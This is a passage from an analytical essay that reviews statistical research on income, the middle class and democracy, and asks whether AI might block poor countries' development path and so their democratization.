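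They also found a gap in Przeworski and Limongi's theory that rich democracies survive because a fight for dictatorial power destroys a lot and gives the winner little he needs. The same reasoning should make the ruler of a rich dictatorship more willing to hold elections.

### Comparing a country with itself

In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) raised a more basic objection. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but their histories differ so much that comparing them reveals little about the effect of income. A better test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it becomes richer. Country fixed effects, which Haber and Menaldo also used to study oil, make this comparison for every country at once. Year fixed effects remove changes that affect the whole world in a given year.

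The study scored each country's democracy from 0 to 1 every five years between 1960 and 2000. Without country fixed effects, the coefficient on income was 0.072, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.010. This means that a country with 10% more income than another scored about 0.007 higher five years later, after adjusting for their starting scores. That effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. With country fixed effects, the coefficient fell to 0.010 and the standard error rose to 0.035, so the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

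This result is weaker than it looks, because two standard errors on either side of 0.010 give a range from −0.06 to 0.08, which just includes the original estimate of 0.072. But other versions of the test also suggest that rising income has little or no positive effect on democracy. A method that corrects for a known bias in data with few observations per country gave a coefficient of −0.129, with an upper limit of about 0.02.

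Even with fixed effects, politics may affect growth, and a war may affect both. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for factors that change a country's income and affect its politics only through that income. They tried the country's savings rate in earlier years and the growth of its trading partners. Neither produced evidence that income makes countries more democratic. They acknowledge that both choices are debatable. For example, people may save less if they expect a revolution.

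"Income and Democracy" argues that the pattern Lipset noticed, that richer countries are more often democratic, comes from events of the past 500 years. Where European colonizers found few people and little disease, they settled, and their institutions protected property and limited rulers. Where they found large populations to exploit, they built coercive states. The first group of countries became rich and democratic and the second became neither, but income did not cause democracy in either group. If this is right, a stall in middle-class growth would not keep many countries authoritarian, because growth would not have made them democratic.

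Treisman doubts that history explains this much. Acemoglu and colleagues use the death rate of early European settlers as a sign of how colonizers behaved, but among former colonies it accounts for less than a tenth of the differences in democracy today. Panama and Indonesia both had high settler mortality and have now held democratic elections for decades. It is hard to explain such changes with a cause that stopped operating centuries ago.

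### Which countries, and which years

Comparing each country with itself over time works badly if most countries barely change. Benhabib, Corvalan and Spiegel (2014), in *Modernization and discrete measures of democracy*, classify every country as either a democracy or not. A standard analysis with fixed effects then drops any country that never switched, which cut their data from 1,114 observations to 431. Among the countries that remained, doubling income raised the chance of being a democracy by 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on the source of the income data.

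When Benhabib and colleagues used a different method that let them keep every country, the effect became much smaller and sometimes statistically insignificant. When they applied that method only to countries whose level of democracy had changed, doubling income added 10 to 12 points. The estimate therefore depends on whether to include countries like Saudi Arabia, which grew much richer and stayed authoritarian. Benhabib and colleagues prefer the smaller sample because a statistical test rejected combining the two groups. But leaving out the autocracies that never changed removes some of the best evidence against an effect of income, so the larger figures are probably too high for predicting how growth would affect a randomly chosen autocracy.

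Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, used every sovereign country with income data from 1820 to 2000. An earlier test by Acemoglu and colleagues went back to 1875 but covered only about 25 countries, with six observations each. Boix found a clear effect of income even with country fixed effects, and it remained when he used four different methods of isolating changes in income from changes in politics. He puts the eventual effect of doubling income at about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 democracy scale. That figure treats a doubling as a full unit on his logarithmic income scale, but it is only about 0.7 of a unit, so the effect is about 0.14.

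Boix can also explain why the earlier studies found no effect. Income had a strong effect between 1850 and 1920, no significant effect between the world wars or at the height of the Cold War, and its strongest effect from the late 1970s. Przeworski and Acemoglu both studied the years after 1945, which include a long stretch when growth did little for democracy. He thinks the effect varied because great powers interfere in the politics of smaller countries. During the Cold War, the United States often backed dictators because it feared that a revolution would benefit the Soviet Union. The effect of income was about twice as large when all the great powers were democracies as when democratic and authoritarian powers competed.

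If that is right, the relationship between income and democracy over the next few decades depends partly on relations between the United States and China. If the world were divided as it was during the Cold War, growth would produce fewer new democracies, so losing that growth to AI would prevent fewer countries from democratizing. But Boix divides two centuries into only four kinds of international order, so the evidence for each comes from one or two historical periods.

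### Twenty years instead of one

Treisman used data from 1820 onwards and kept country and year fixed effects, but he varied the length of the period he studied. For each autocracy, he took income at the start of a period and checked whether the country had become a democracy by the end. The table shows how many percentage points a tenfold higher income, say $10,000 per person instead of $1,000, adds to the probability of becoming a democracy.

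| Length of period | Competitive elections | Liberal democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 10 | 7 |
| 10 years | 37 | 13 |
| 20 years | 69 | 23 |

Some of this increase is to be expected, because a country has twenty times as many chances to change in twenty years as in one. For liberal democracy, this accounts for the whole increase, since 1.4 points a year for twenty years would come to 28. For competitive elections, 1.5 points a year would come to only 30, less than half of the 69 that Treisman found. The rest suggests that the effect is delayed, as his theory of triggers would predict.

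Longer periods leave fewer observations, and the 20-year estimate for competitive elections uses 307. Its likely range is 29 to 109 points. The range for liberal democracy, −2 to 47, includes zero. Results above 100 points are impossible, but they appear because the method fits a straight line to a probability. The estimate is therefore a rough average that will be wrong for some countries.

Oil states are the main exceptions to the pattern that rich countries are democracies. In data up to 2016, Treisman found that the only countries with incomes above about $25,000 per person were established democracies, autocracies with huge oil revenues, and Singapore. China, at under $15,000, was still in a range where authoritarian rule is common. If its income keeps growing for another decade or two, it will become the most important test of whether a large country without much oil can be rich and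 authoritarian.

### When growth lowers the score

The newest study, *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), reaches almost the opposite conclusion for poor countries. In its model, people divide their time between earning money and demanding political rights. When poor people's wages rise, they work more and protest less, because an extra hour of work buys things their families badly need. Rich people need the extra money less, so when their wages rise they give more time to politics.

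They tested this on 151 countries from 1960 to 2010, using fixed effects and two straight lines that meet at an income of $40,000 per person in 2017 prices. Each extra $1,000 lowered a country's democracy score five years later by 0.83 points out of 100 below that income, and raised it by 0.10 points above it. A single straight line through the same data would show no effect, which they think explains why Acemoglu and colleagues found none.

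Nearly all developing countries are below $40,000, so on these figures slow growth would make them more democratic. This agrees with the earlier evidence that recessions can lead to democratic reform and that fast growth keeps dictators in power. A study that looks five years ahead may mostly measure such short-term effects.

The result is sensitive to the method. Debowicz and colleagues chose $40,000 after trying several turning points. At $35,000, neither line had a statistically significant slope. With V-Dem's democracy scores, their preferred method gave significant results at $50,000 and $70,000 but not at $40,000. When they fitted a smooth curve instead of two lines, the turning point was about $150,000, higher than almost any country's income. With observations twenty years apart, the two-line version again gave no significant result, though that left at most three observations per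 country.

Measuring income in dollars instead of proportions also matters. An extra $1,000 would more than double average income in the poorest countries but make little difference to a country at $35,000, yet the model predicts the same effect in both. The rising line is hard to interpret too, since most countries above $40,000 were either oil exporters or democracies that already had high scores. The falling line holds up better because it appeared at almost every turning point tested, though the smooth-curve version also survived the removal of oil producers.

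### What twenty years of slow growth would cost

Suppose an autocracy's income per person would have grown by 4% a year for twenty years, and AI cuts this to 1%. Income then rises by a factor of 1.22 instead of 2.19, so it ends up about 44% lower than it would have been. Treisman uses a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold difference in income counts as 1, so a 44% loss counts as about 0.25. The loss for competitive elections is therefore roughly a quarter of 69 points, or about 18, and the loss for liberal democracy is about 6.

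The other estimates can be applied to the same lost income. The effects on democracy scores are in points out of 100.

| Estimate | What it predicts | Effect of 44% lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman | Chance of competitive elections within the next 20 years | 18 points lower |
| Treisman | Chance of liberal democracy within the next 20 years | 6 points lower |
| Treisman | Chance of competitive elections within the next year | 0.4 points lower |
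| Boix | Democracy score in the long run | 12 points lower |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, without country fixed effects | Democracy score after five years | 4 points lower |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, with country fixed effects | Democracy score after five years | 0.6 points lower |
| Debowicz and colleagues, for a country that starts at $10,000 | Democracy score after five years | 8 points higher |

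An effect of 18 points would be large. If the country's chance of introducing competitive elections would otherwise have been 50%, it would fall to 32%. Given the uncertainty in Treisman's estimate, the loss could be anywhere from 7 to 28 points. But minimally competitive elections are a low standard. Some countries that V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies, such as the Philippines, probably meet it already.

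The effect would also come late. Treisman measures income at the start of each 20-year period, so two decades of slow growth would lower the chance of democracy over the following two decades. If the slowdown began in 2027, it would mostly affect transitions between 2047 and 2067. In the meantime, the loss of income would build up gradually, and frustration over slower growth could make democracy more likely.

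The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Income causes democracy, and the size of the effect is the same in every country and period. Boix's results cast doubt on the second part.
- The country would have grown by 4% without AI. Few countries keep that up for twenty years, and one that would have grown by 2% loses only about 18% of its income, which lowers the chance of competitive elections by 6 points.
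- Income lost to AI has the same political effect as income lost for any other reason.
- The stall shows up in national income. If AI raised a country's output while its middle class stood still, the calculation would show no loss at all.

The last two assumptions are the most doubtful for AI. Income in these studies is a rough measure of modernization, including new kinds of work. Treisman describes a theory that office work makes people want a say in politics because it requires them to use their own judgment instead of following a routine. If AI did that work, a country could reach $20,000 per person with far fewer office workers than South Korea had at the same income. The regressions would then overstate its chance of becoming a democracy, and a calculation based on lost income would understate the harm to democratization.

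### Counting the middle class itself

Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring the middle class directly, but few have done so across many countries. Chun, Hasan and colleagues (2016) ran the broadest test in *The role of middle class in democratic diffusion*, which covers 145 countries from 1985 to 2013. They used several measures of the middle class and a statistical method that accounts for how heavily a country's democracy today depends on its democracy in the recent past. In developing countries outside Eastern Europe and Central Asia, they found strong support for the view that a growing middle class brings democracy.

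Rosenfeld's work on the former Soviet Union offers one reason for the exclusion, since a middle class that depends on the state may not want democracy. But the years covered also include the collapse of communism, when more than a dozen countries changed their governments at almost the same time for reasons that had little to do with the recent growth of their middle classes. Either explanation would fit. If state employment is the reason, the result may not apply to the Gulf or China, but if the Soviet collapse is the reason, it might apply everywhere now.

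In developing countries outside East Asia and the Pacific, Chun and colleagues also found evidence that a larger middle class helps democracy spread from one country to its neighbors. If so, a stall in the growth of one country's middle class could make democracy less likely in neighboring countries, an effect that calculations for a single country leave out.

It is hard to separate the effect of the middle class from the effect of income in any such test. If the middle class means people above a fixed income, it grows almost automatically when the country gets richer. Corvalan's comparison of income shares avoids this problem but does not show what causes what. The argument about AI concerns countries where national income might rise while the middle class does not grow, so the most useful evidence would come from countries where this has already happened. Nobody seems to have studied these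 countries systematically.

### Do richer democracies last longer?

Przeworski and his critics agree that democracies last longer in rich countries. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns that Boix counts up to 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third between $2,500 and $5,000, and the rest, about one in six, between $5,000 and $10,000. Treisman estimates that a democracy's chance of still being democratic twenty years later rises from about zero at an income of $2,000 to near certainty at $10,000.

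Slow growth appears to threaten existing democracies more than it hinders the creation of new ones. Using the same standard of competitive elections, Treisman's estimates imply that the same 44% loss of income would lower a democracy's chance of surviving the next twenty years by about 33 points and an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy by 18 points. The survival estimate comes from only 146 observations, and its likely range is 11 to 54 points.

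Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, dispute even the claim that higher income protects existing democracies. They agree that democracies poorer than the world average suffered more coups between 1955 and 1990. But a democracy was no more likely to have a coup when it was poorer than its own average for the period. With country fixed effects, income did not predict breakdowns or transitions to democracy, either after 1960 or in a smaller group of countries followed from 1875. On this view, Ghana's democracy is at greater risk than Norway's because of lasting differences between the two countries, and a few bad decades for Ghana's economy would not add much to the risk.

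The two sides' findings are partly compatible. Treisman also uses country fixed effects and finds no significant effect of income on the survival of competitive elections over one, five or ten years, but a large effect over twenty. Comparisons over five years, like the one in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, would miss an effect that slow. A middle-class stall might last for decades, so the 20-year estimate is more relevant here, but it also rests on the least data.

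Boix's upper limit of $10,000 may no longer hold in 2026. The figure is in 1996 prices and equals roughly $20,000 now. V-Dem reclassified Hungary from a democracy to an electoral autocracy in the late 2010s, when its income was clearly above the limit. It had done the same with Turkey, whose income was closer to the limit, a few years earlier. The limit looks safer on a stricter definition of breakdown. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) uses an updated list of democracies that Boix helped compile. The paper leaves out countries where soldiers had seized power. It mentions only one country, Venezuela, that was slowly losing its democracy after 1995 and that the list counted as an autocracy by 2020.

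No country as rich as Germany or Japan is today has stopped being a democracy. That is reassuring about the countries that now lead in AI, but this record covers only complete breakdowns, so it excludes changes like V-Dem's 2025 downgrade of the United States.

### Inequality and slow erosion

Elected leaders now do more damage to democracies than coups do. Rau and Stokes studied democratic erosion, in which a government weakens both the checks on it from voters and the press and those from courts and parliament. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for general readers published by the US teachers' union AFT, lists Turkey, Ukraine, the United States, Venezuela and Zambia among these countries, and Canada, Finland and Portugal among those that avoided erosion.

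Inequality predicted democratic erosion much better than income did. In any given year, a country as equal as Sweden, with a Gini coefficient of 0.26 after taxes and transfers, has an estimated 4% chance of being in a period of erosion. The estimate is 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States, at 0.38, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. National income had no visible effect until Rau and Stokes accounted for erosion becoming more common over time, and even then the effect was only marginally significant. Moving from the middle of the inequality ranking to the top quarter raised the risk more than twice as much as falling from the middle of the income ranking to the bottom quarter.

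The link between inequality and democratic erosion held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, which used shares of income and of wealth as well as the Gini coefficient. The richest 1%'s share of wealth predicted erosion slightly better than the other measures. The proposed explanation is that inequality divides voters into hostile camps and makes people cynical about institutions, so more of them will tolerate a leader who attacks the courts or the press.

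But the main results compare different countries, a kind of comparison that Acemoglu and colleagues distrust. South Africa differs from Sweden in much more than its distribution of income. There are also only 22 eroding countries, and a country in a long period of erosion contributes many years to the count, so the 1,900 observations provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Rau and Stokes correct their uncertainty estimates for this repetition, and the result remains significant.

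Boix, by contrast, cites a study he wrote with two colleagues. It covers every sovereign country since 1900 and finds that high income cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability. Both findings may be correct, because a rich country can keep holding elections while its courts lose some of their independence. But if AI made a country both richer and more unequal, Boix would expect its democracy to survive, while Rau and Stokes would expect more attacks on its institutions.

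## Is AI making it harder for poor countries to build a middle class?

AI has already reduced hiring for some office jobs in India and China, but there is no measured case yet of it stopping the growth of a country's middle class. The fear that it will is based on how countries usually escape poverty, by moving from farming to simple export manufacturing and then to higher-value industry and services, a path known as the development ladder. AI could block that path without taking anyone's current job, so counts of threatened jobs can be misleading.

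### How South Korea climbed

Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, uses South Korea as the model case. South Korean income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020, roughly a fifty-fold increase after adjusting for US inflation. The country exported textiles in the 1960s, built up heavy industry in the 1970s and moved into electronics in the 1980s.

Low wages made the first step of industrialization possible. A garment worker who earns $3 a day costs one-fiftieth as much as an American who earns $150, a saving that more than covers shipping and some loss of quality. Simple factories also needed little capital, and profits from each stage helped pay for the next. Workers who had learned quality control or precision assembly later started businesses or trained others. As factories became more complex, they needed more technicians, engineers and managers,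 so industrialization produced a middle class as well as exports. South Korea also had strong economic institutions and American support, so cheap labor does not fully explain its growth.

Building a middle class was getting harder for poor countries before ChatGPT. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), the economist Dani Rodrik showed that countries now start losing factory jobs, as a share of employment, at much lower incomes than earlier industrializers did. Since 1990, manufacturing employment has peaked at about 40% of the income at which it used to peak. It peaked at around $14,000 per person in 1990 prices in Britain and Sweden, and at around $700 in India and many African countries. Latin America was affected most, while Asian exporters mostly avoided the decline. Rodrik blamed labor-saving technology and global competition, and expected political damage as well as slower growth.

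Haraguchi and colleagues (2017) disputed part of this in *The Importance of Manufacturing in Economic Development*. They found that manufacturing's share of world employment had hardly changed since 1970 because the jobs had moved to a few populous countries, above all China. If they are right, other countries could get those jobs as Chinese wages rise, as China once got them from its richer neighbors. It therefore matters whether Chinese factories respond to higher wages by moving or by buying robots.

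### Four ways AI could block the path

Many countries have hoped to skip mass manufacturing and sell office work to foreign clients instead, and AI could close off this route first. Cheng reports that such work pays two to four times as much as manufacturing. Kenya plans to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and in 2013 Rwanda adopted a plan to become the "Singapore of Africa". An AI system that answers calls or processes invoices costs almost nothing for each additional task, so countries may not be able to win the work back by offering lower wages.

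Factories could also become too expensive for newcomers. Competitive garment plants are starting to need AI-guided cutting and inventory systems, and electronics plants rely on automated assembly and optical inspection. Established producers can pay for this equipment out of profits, but a country that has never had a garment industry would have to borrow.

Production could also move back to rich countries, as Boix warned. In an invented example, a worker sews ten shirts a day. At Cheng's wages, labor costs 30 cents a shirt in the poor country and $15 in the United States. If shipping and delay add 70 cents, the imported shirt costs $1. An automated American plant can compete only if it makes a shirt for less than $1, which is under a fifteenth of the American labor cost. This is why cheap labor has survived several waves of automation. But once the plant's cost falls below 70 cents, no wage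 in the poor country is low enough to compete. The poor country could buy the same machines, but it would still have to pay for shipping.

The fourth danger is that even if factories come, workers might learn very little in them. A highly automated plant employs fewer people, so fewer leave with skills they can pass on. The jobs AI creates may not make up for this. According to GIGA, a German institute that studies world regions, data annotation (labeling images and text for AI developers) pays very low wages in the Global South and offers few chances to build skills or move up.

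Some evidence supports the argument about services, but the argument about factories is still a forecast. Cheng agrees that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

### Why so few jobs look threatened

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries than in rich ones. To make such estimates, researchers treat each occupation as a list of tasks, use experts, surveys or AI models to judge which tasks generative AI could perform, and combine the scores by occupation and then by country. AI is likely to automate a job if it could do most of the tasks, and more likely to make the worker more productive if it could do only some of them. The Bank's economists estimate that 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries are of the second kind, close to the 18.7% in rich ones.

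Other institutions get larger numbers because they count more kinds of exposure. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3% are in the most exposed group. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) 2024 estimate is higher. It covers AI in general and includes jobs that AI would help as well as those it would replace.

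| Estimate | High-income countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) |
| World Bank, jobs AI could make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) |
| ILO, any exposure to generative AI | 34% | 11% (low-income) |
| IMF, any exposure to AI | 60% | 40% (emerging), 26% (low-income) |

All three find that exposure to AI is lower in poorer countries. Their findings are not independent, because the World Bank's figures build on an index that ILO researchers developed. The Bank's economists also warn that exposure differs from actual use, that the scores involve judgment, and that the task lists describe jobs as they are now.

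The last limitation matters most for the middle class. Poorer countries score low on exposure because so many of their people farm, trade in markets or build houses. As a country develops, people leave that work for jobs that AI can do more easily. If a country with 50 million workers acquired the mix of jobs that rich countries have today, its share of jobs at risk would rise from 4.5% to 14.2%, or from about 2.3 million to 7.1 million. About two thirds of the threatened jobs would be ones that don't exist yet. If AI prevented them from appearing, nobody would be laid off, and today's exposure figures would not include most of the loss.

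Recent history supports this reading. The World Bank found that in low- and middle-income countries, the sectors most exposed to AI gained employment share between 2012 and 2023, while the least exposed sectors lost it. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services accounted for 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of growth.

In Latin America, AI threatens jobs that the middle class already holds. *Artificial intelligence is transforming middle-class jobs. Can it also help the poor?* (López-Calva, Rodríguez-Castelán and Winkler, 2025) reports that 1 to 6% of jobs there face a high risk of automation, mainly in banking, customer support and the public sector. Women and young people hold a disproportionate share of these jobs. The public-sector jobs may be safer than this suggests, because a government can keep clerks whose work a machine could do.

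### What has happened to hiring

Job advertisements give the best early evidence, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Researchers cited by the World Bank compared online advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, demand for jobs that AI could replace fell clearly in high-income countries. In the other countries the fall was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Online advertisements miss most hiring in poor countries, where people find work through relatives or work for themselves.

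The effects on some groups were larger than the average. In South Asia, monthly job advertisements fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. In India, the decline was greatest at entry level. A study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found the greatest losses among entry-level positions, well-paid positions and those requiring a high level of education, especially in larger and richer cities. These jobs let graduates join the middle class, so even small losses could produce the disappointed hopes that Hirschman and Rothschild described.

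A 20% drop still has little effect on a whole economy. If such jobs are 4.5% of the total and are advertised in proportion, total hiring falls by 0.9%. But if they are a third of the jobs that would bring new people into the middle class, hiring into the middle class falls by almost 7%. The second share is the one that matters for the growth of the middle class, but it is much less well known.

Who adopts AI also matters. The World Bank attributes AI's weak effect in poorer countries partly to slower adoption there, and expects the pace of adoption to matter more than technical progress. That is reasonable for a shop in Nairobi with local customers, but a call center in Manila can lose work when an American bank adopts AI, even if Filipino companies do not. The Bank's South Asian data fit this explanation. Across about 196,000 firms, moving from the lower to the upper part of the exposure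 ranking was associated with 1.6% fewer job advertisements, and the effect was larger in firms with foreign owners or customers than in local ones.

In India's IT industry, it is hard to tell AI's effect from the effects of weak demand or changing skills. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI was the reason. Such statements are weak evidence, because companies have motives to deny AI's role and also to cite it, since citing AI makes cuts look modern.

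The Philippines has about 1.3 million outsourcing workers, according to the World Bank. In one of the best studies of AI at work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports that output rose 15% overall and about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience performed as well as those with six months' experience and no assistant.

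The result could help or harm Filipino workers. If each agent is 15% more productive, 13% fewer agents can handle the same number of calls. But each call also costs less, so clients may send more of them. Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, thinks cheap machine expertise threatens the service exports of both India and the Philippines. In the studies the World Bank reviews, AI increased outsourcing as a whole in some, reduced it in others and made no measurable difference in the rest. The assistant in the Philippine study only advised agents, whereas a system that takes calls itself would replace them.

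The widely quoted figure of a million outsourcing jobs in Kenya is a target. Cheng repeats a widely quoted forecast that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, and another forecast is that India could lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs within three years. Generative AI works with text, images and code, so sewing has little exposure to it. The threat to garment workers would come from robots that can handle soft cloth.

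### Work that people sell online

Online freelancing lets someone in Lagos or Lahore earn money from foreign clients without a local employer, but AI is quickly getting better at this kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real, paid freelance projects in fields such as design, video and data analysis. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When they introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

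An example shows why this change may matter more than one would expect from the numbers. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200 or have an AI agent try first. The attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $20. If it fails, the client hires the freelancer.

| Success rate of the AI agent | Client's average cost | Freelancer's share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $225 | 97.5%, if the client tried AI first |
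| 21% | $188 | 79% |
| 41.3% | $147 | 59% |

At a 2.5% success rate, the client would waste money by trying AI first, so the freelancer in practice keeps every project. Trying AI first saves money once the success rate exceeds 15%. The best agents passed that threshold within about a year, while still failing most of the time. The threshold would be higher for a client who needs one person to manage a long project or whose brief is vague.

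The World Bank reports that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one major freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. But agents that could complete only one project in forty cannot have caused most of that decline. Clients may have used chatbots for small tasks they would once have posted as jobs, such as translating a page or writing a product description. Some may have moved to other platforms or spent less for reasons unrelated to AI. Any effect of agents like Fable 5.2 will appear in later figures.

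### The case for faster growth

Optimists think AI could help make up for the shortage of skilled people in poor countries. If nurses, teachers and shopkeepers can get expert advice from a phone, a country needs fewer specialists to raise productivity. Leigh cites an experiment in which access to AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. If that carries over to poor countries, people without a degree could do work that used to require one.

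Nearly 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in firms of fewer than ten people, so small businesses are the obvious place to look for AI's effect on the middle class. About a fifth of small firms in World Bank surveys of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand already use chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The World Bank surveys cover only registered firms with at least five employees, so they leave out most small businesses. In an experiment in Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped owners whose businesses were already doing well but made weaker businesses do worse. The owners of weaker businesses tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit them. AI might therefore lift part of the lower middle class and set others back.

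Some gains in schooling look large for their cost. In Ghana, Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, raised scores by about a year's worth of learning after eight months of two half-hour sessions a week, at a cost of about $5 per student. Health care has fewer good results. An Indian tool that analyzes the sound of coughs identified nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, but only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

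Better schooling helps build a middle class only if graduates find suitable work. A child who learns mathematics from Rori in 2026 will look for a job in the late 2030s, when offices may need fewer people. Better health care has a more direct effect, because a serious illness can push a family back into poverty.

Cheap open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, make these gains more plausible. The smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, few enough to run on a laptop or phone. Latin American developers adapted an open model from Meta to make Latam-GPT, and a Kenyan health service answers mothers' questions with an open model adapted to Swahili. The World Bank finds that a declining share of notable new models is open, so access could narrow again.

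Many countries do not yet meet the World Bank's conditions for these gains, such as internet access and skills. About 2.2 billion people in developing countries are still offline. In the Asia-Pacific region, a quarter of people are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* makes a similar point about health care, where better diagnosis does little if clinics lack medicine. *AI Has a Labor Problem*, a critique from the left, argues that experience with gig work, such as driving for ride-hailing apps, gives reason to doubt the World Bank's optimism without strong regulation.

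### Richer, but further behind

Even when the conditions hold, AI may help rich countries more. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that developing economies can sustain in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%. Developing economies would still grow faster, but the ratio of advanced economies' total output to theirs would take about 56 years to halve instead of 25. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), an IMF study, also found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones.

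These estimates predict that poor countries will get richer but not catch up with rich countries as fast as they otherwise would have. They do not predict the fall from 4% growth to 1% that would most harm the chances of democracy. Slower catch-up matters less for a middle class that economists define by a fixed income than for people who compare themselves with foreigners.

Slow adoption of AI can widen the income gap between rich and poor countries even if the delay never grows. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists on a hill: when the road turns downhill, a rider thirty seconds ahead gains distance but is still thirty seconds ahead. If a poor country reaches each level of output ten years after a rich one, the rich country is 22% richer when both grow 2% a year and 159% richer when both grow 10%. The 10% rate is an assumption, and AI may not produce growth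 that fast.

If AI replaces only skilled workers, it may narrow the gap in average wages between rich and poor countries, contrary to what most people expect. *What will AI do to global inequality* adds AI to the Heckscher-Ohlin model, a standard theory of trade in which countries export what their most plentiful resources produce. In this case, skilled pay falls and unskilled pay rises everywhere. Average wages converge because rich countries have many skilled workers and poor countries have many unskilled ones. But the owners of AI, who mostly live in rich countries, receive a new income that can outweigh this convergence.

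In an invented example that uses the same logic, the North has 20 people, 60% of them skilled, and the South has 80 people, 20% of them skilled. AI's owners earn 400 in total, and 80% of it goes to the North.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of an unskilled worker | 10 | 15 |
| Wage of a skilled worker | 30 | 15 |
| Average income in the South | 14 | 16 |
| Average income in the North | 22 | 31 |

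In the trade model, the average Southerner becomes richer. A Southern garment worker's income rises by 50%, while a Southern accountant's falls by half. If the threshold for the middle class is an income of 12, the Southern middle class grows from 20% of people to all of them, but the professionals whom sociologists call middle class lose their advantage. Whether the political effects of a middle class would survive depends on which definition matters. Workers with rising wages might be able to organize, but the model has no growth over time, so workers do not keep moving up. It also assumes that machines cannot sew. If robots took over garment work too, the Southern garment worker's gain would disappear.

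### The ruling class and everyone below it

In rich countries, the best-paid employees are often investors as well. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, call this "homoploutia" and count the people who are in the top tenth for wages, for income from capital and for total income. About 3% of the US population qualifies, a share that has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico the share is less than 1%, and Brazil, Colombia and Peru are similar. Milanović and Gilman expect AI to rearrange the relationship between labor and capital. The summary accompanying the Italian translation, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), says the forty-year period in which the same people held the best jobs and much of the financial income is ending.

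Their Latin American comparison implies that AI could hurt the middle class more in poorer countries. A well-paid American lawyer whose work AI takes over may still live off investments, but a Mexican lawyer usually owns too little to do that. If AI cut professional pay in both countries, the incomes of Mexico's professionals would fall further, and the gap between owners of capital and everyone else would widen sooner there.

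*Robotize this* (Kapanadze, 2026), an essay responding to another pessimist, uses history to argue for the opposite expectation. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the people who left it found work in factories and services. In the 1950s the shipping container cut the cost of loading a ton of cargo from $5.86 to 16 cents. It wiped out most dockworkers' jobs but greatly increased world trade. Poor countries benefited because cheap shipping let them sell their shirts abroad, so a technology that destroys jobs in one place can help people move up economically in another.

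This is a fair warning against counting only losses, but American farm workers could move to growing factories in their own country. A Kenyan who leaves farming needs the jobs that AI may be removing, and any new ones might appear in California. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, accepts that AI may complement some kinds of work, but thinks that so far we mostly see it replacing workers.

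The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation, proposes a different route. AI would make farming, mining and commodity-based manufacturing more productive, and the export earnings would pay for many more jobs in health care, education, construction, tourism and public administration. The need for health workers alone is large, since the World Health Organization projects that Africa will be 6.1 million short by 2030. Such a country could have a large middle class without export factories. But many of its nurses, teachers and officials would work for the government, which would depend partly on mineral income. For democracy, this raises both Rosenfeld's concern about a middle class that depends on the state and, in milder form, the problems of the oil economies that Ross studied.

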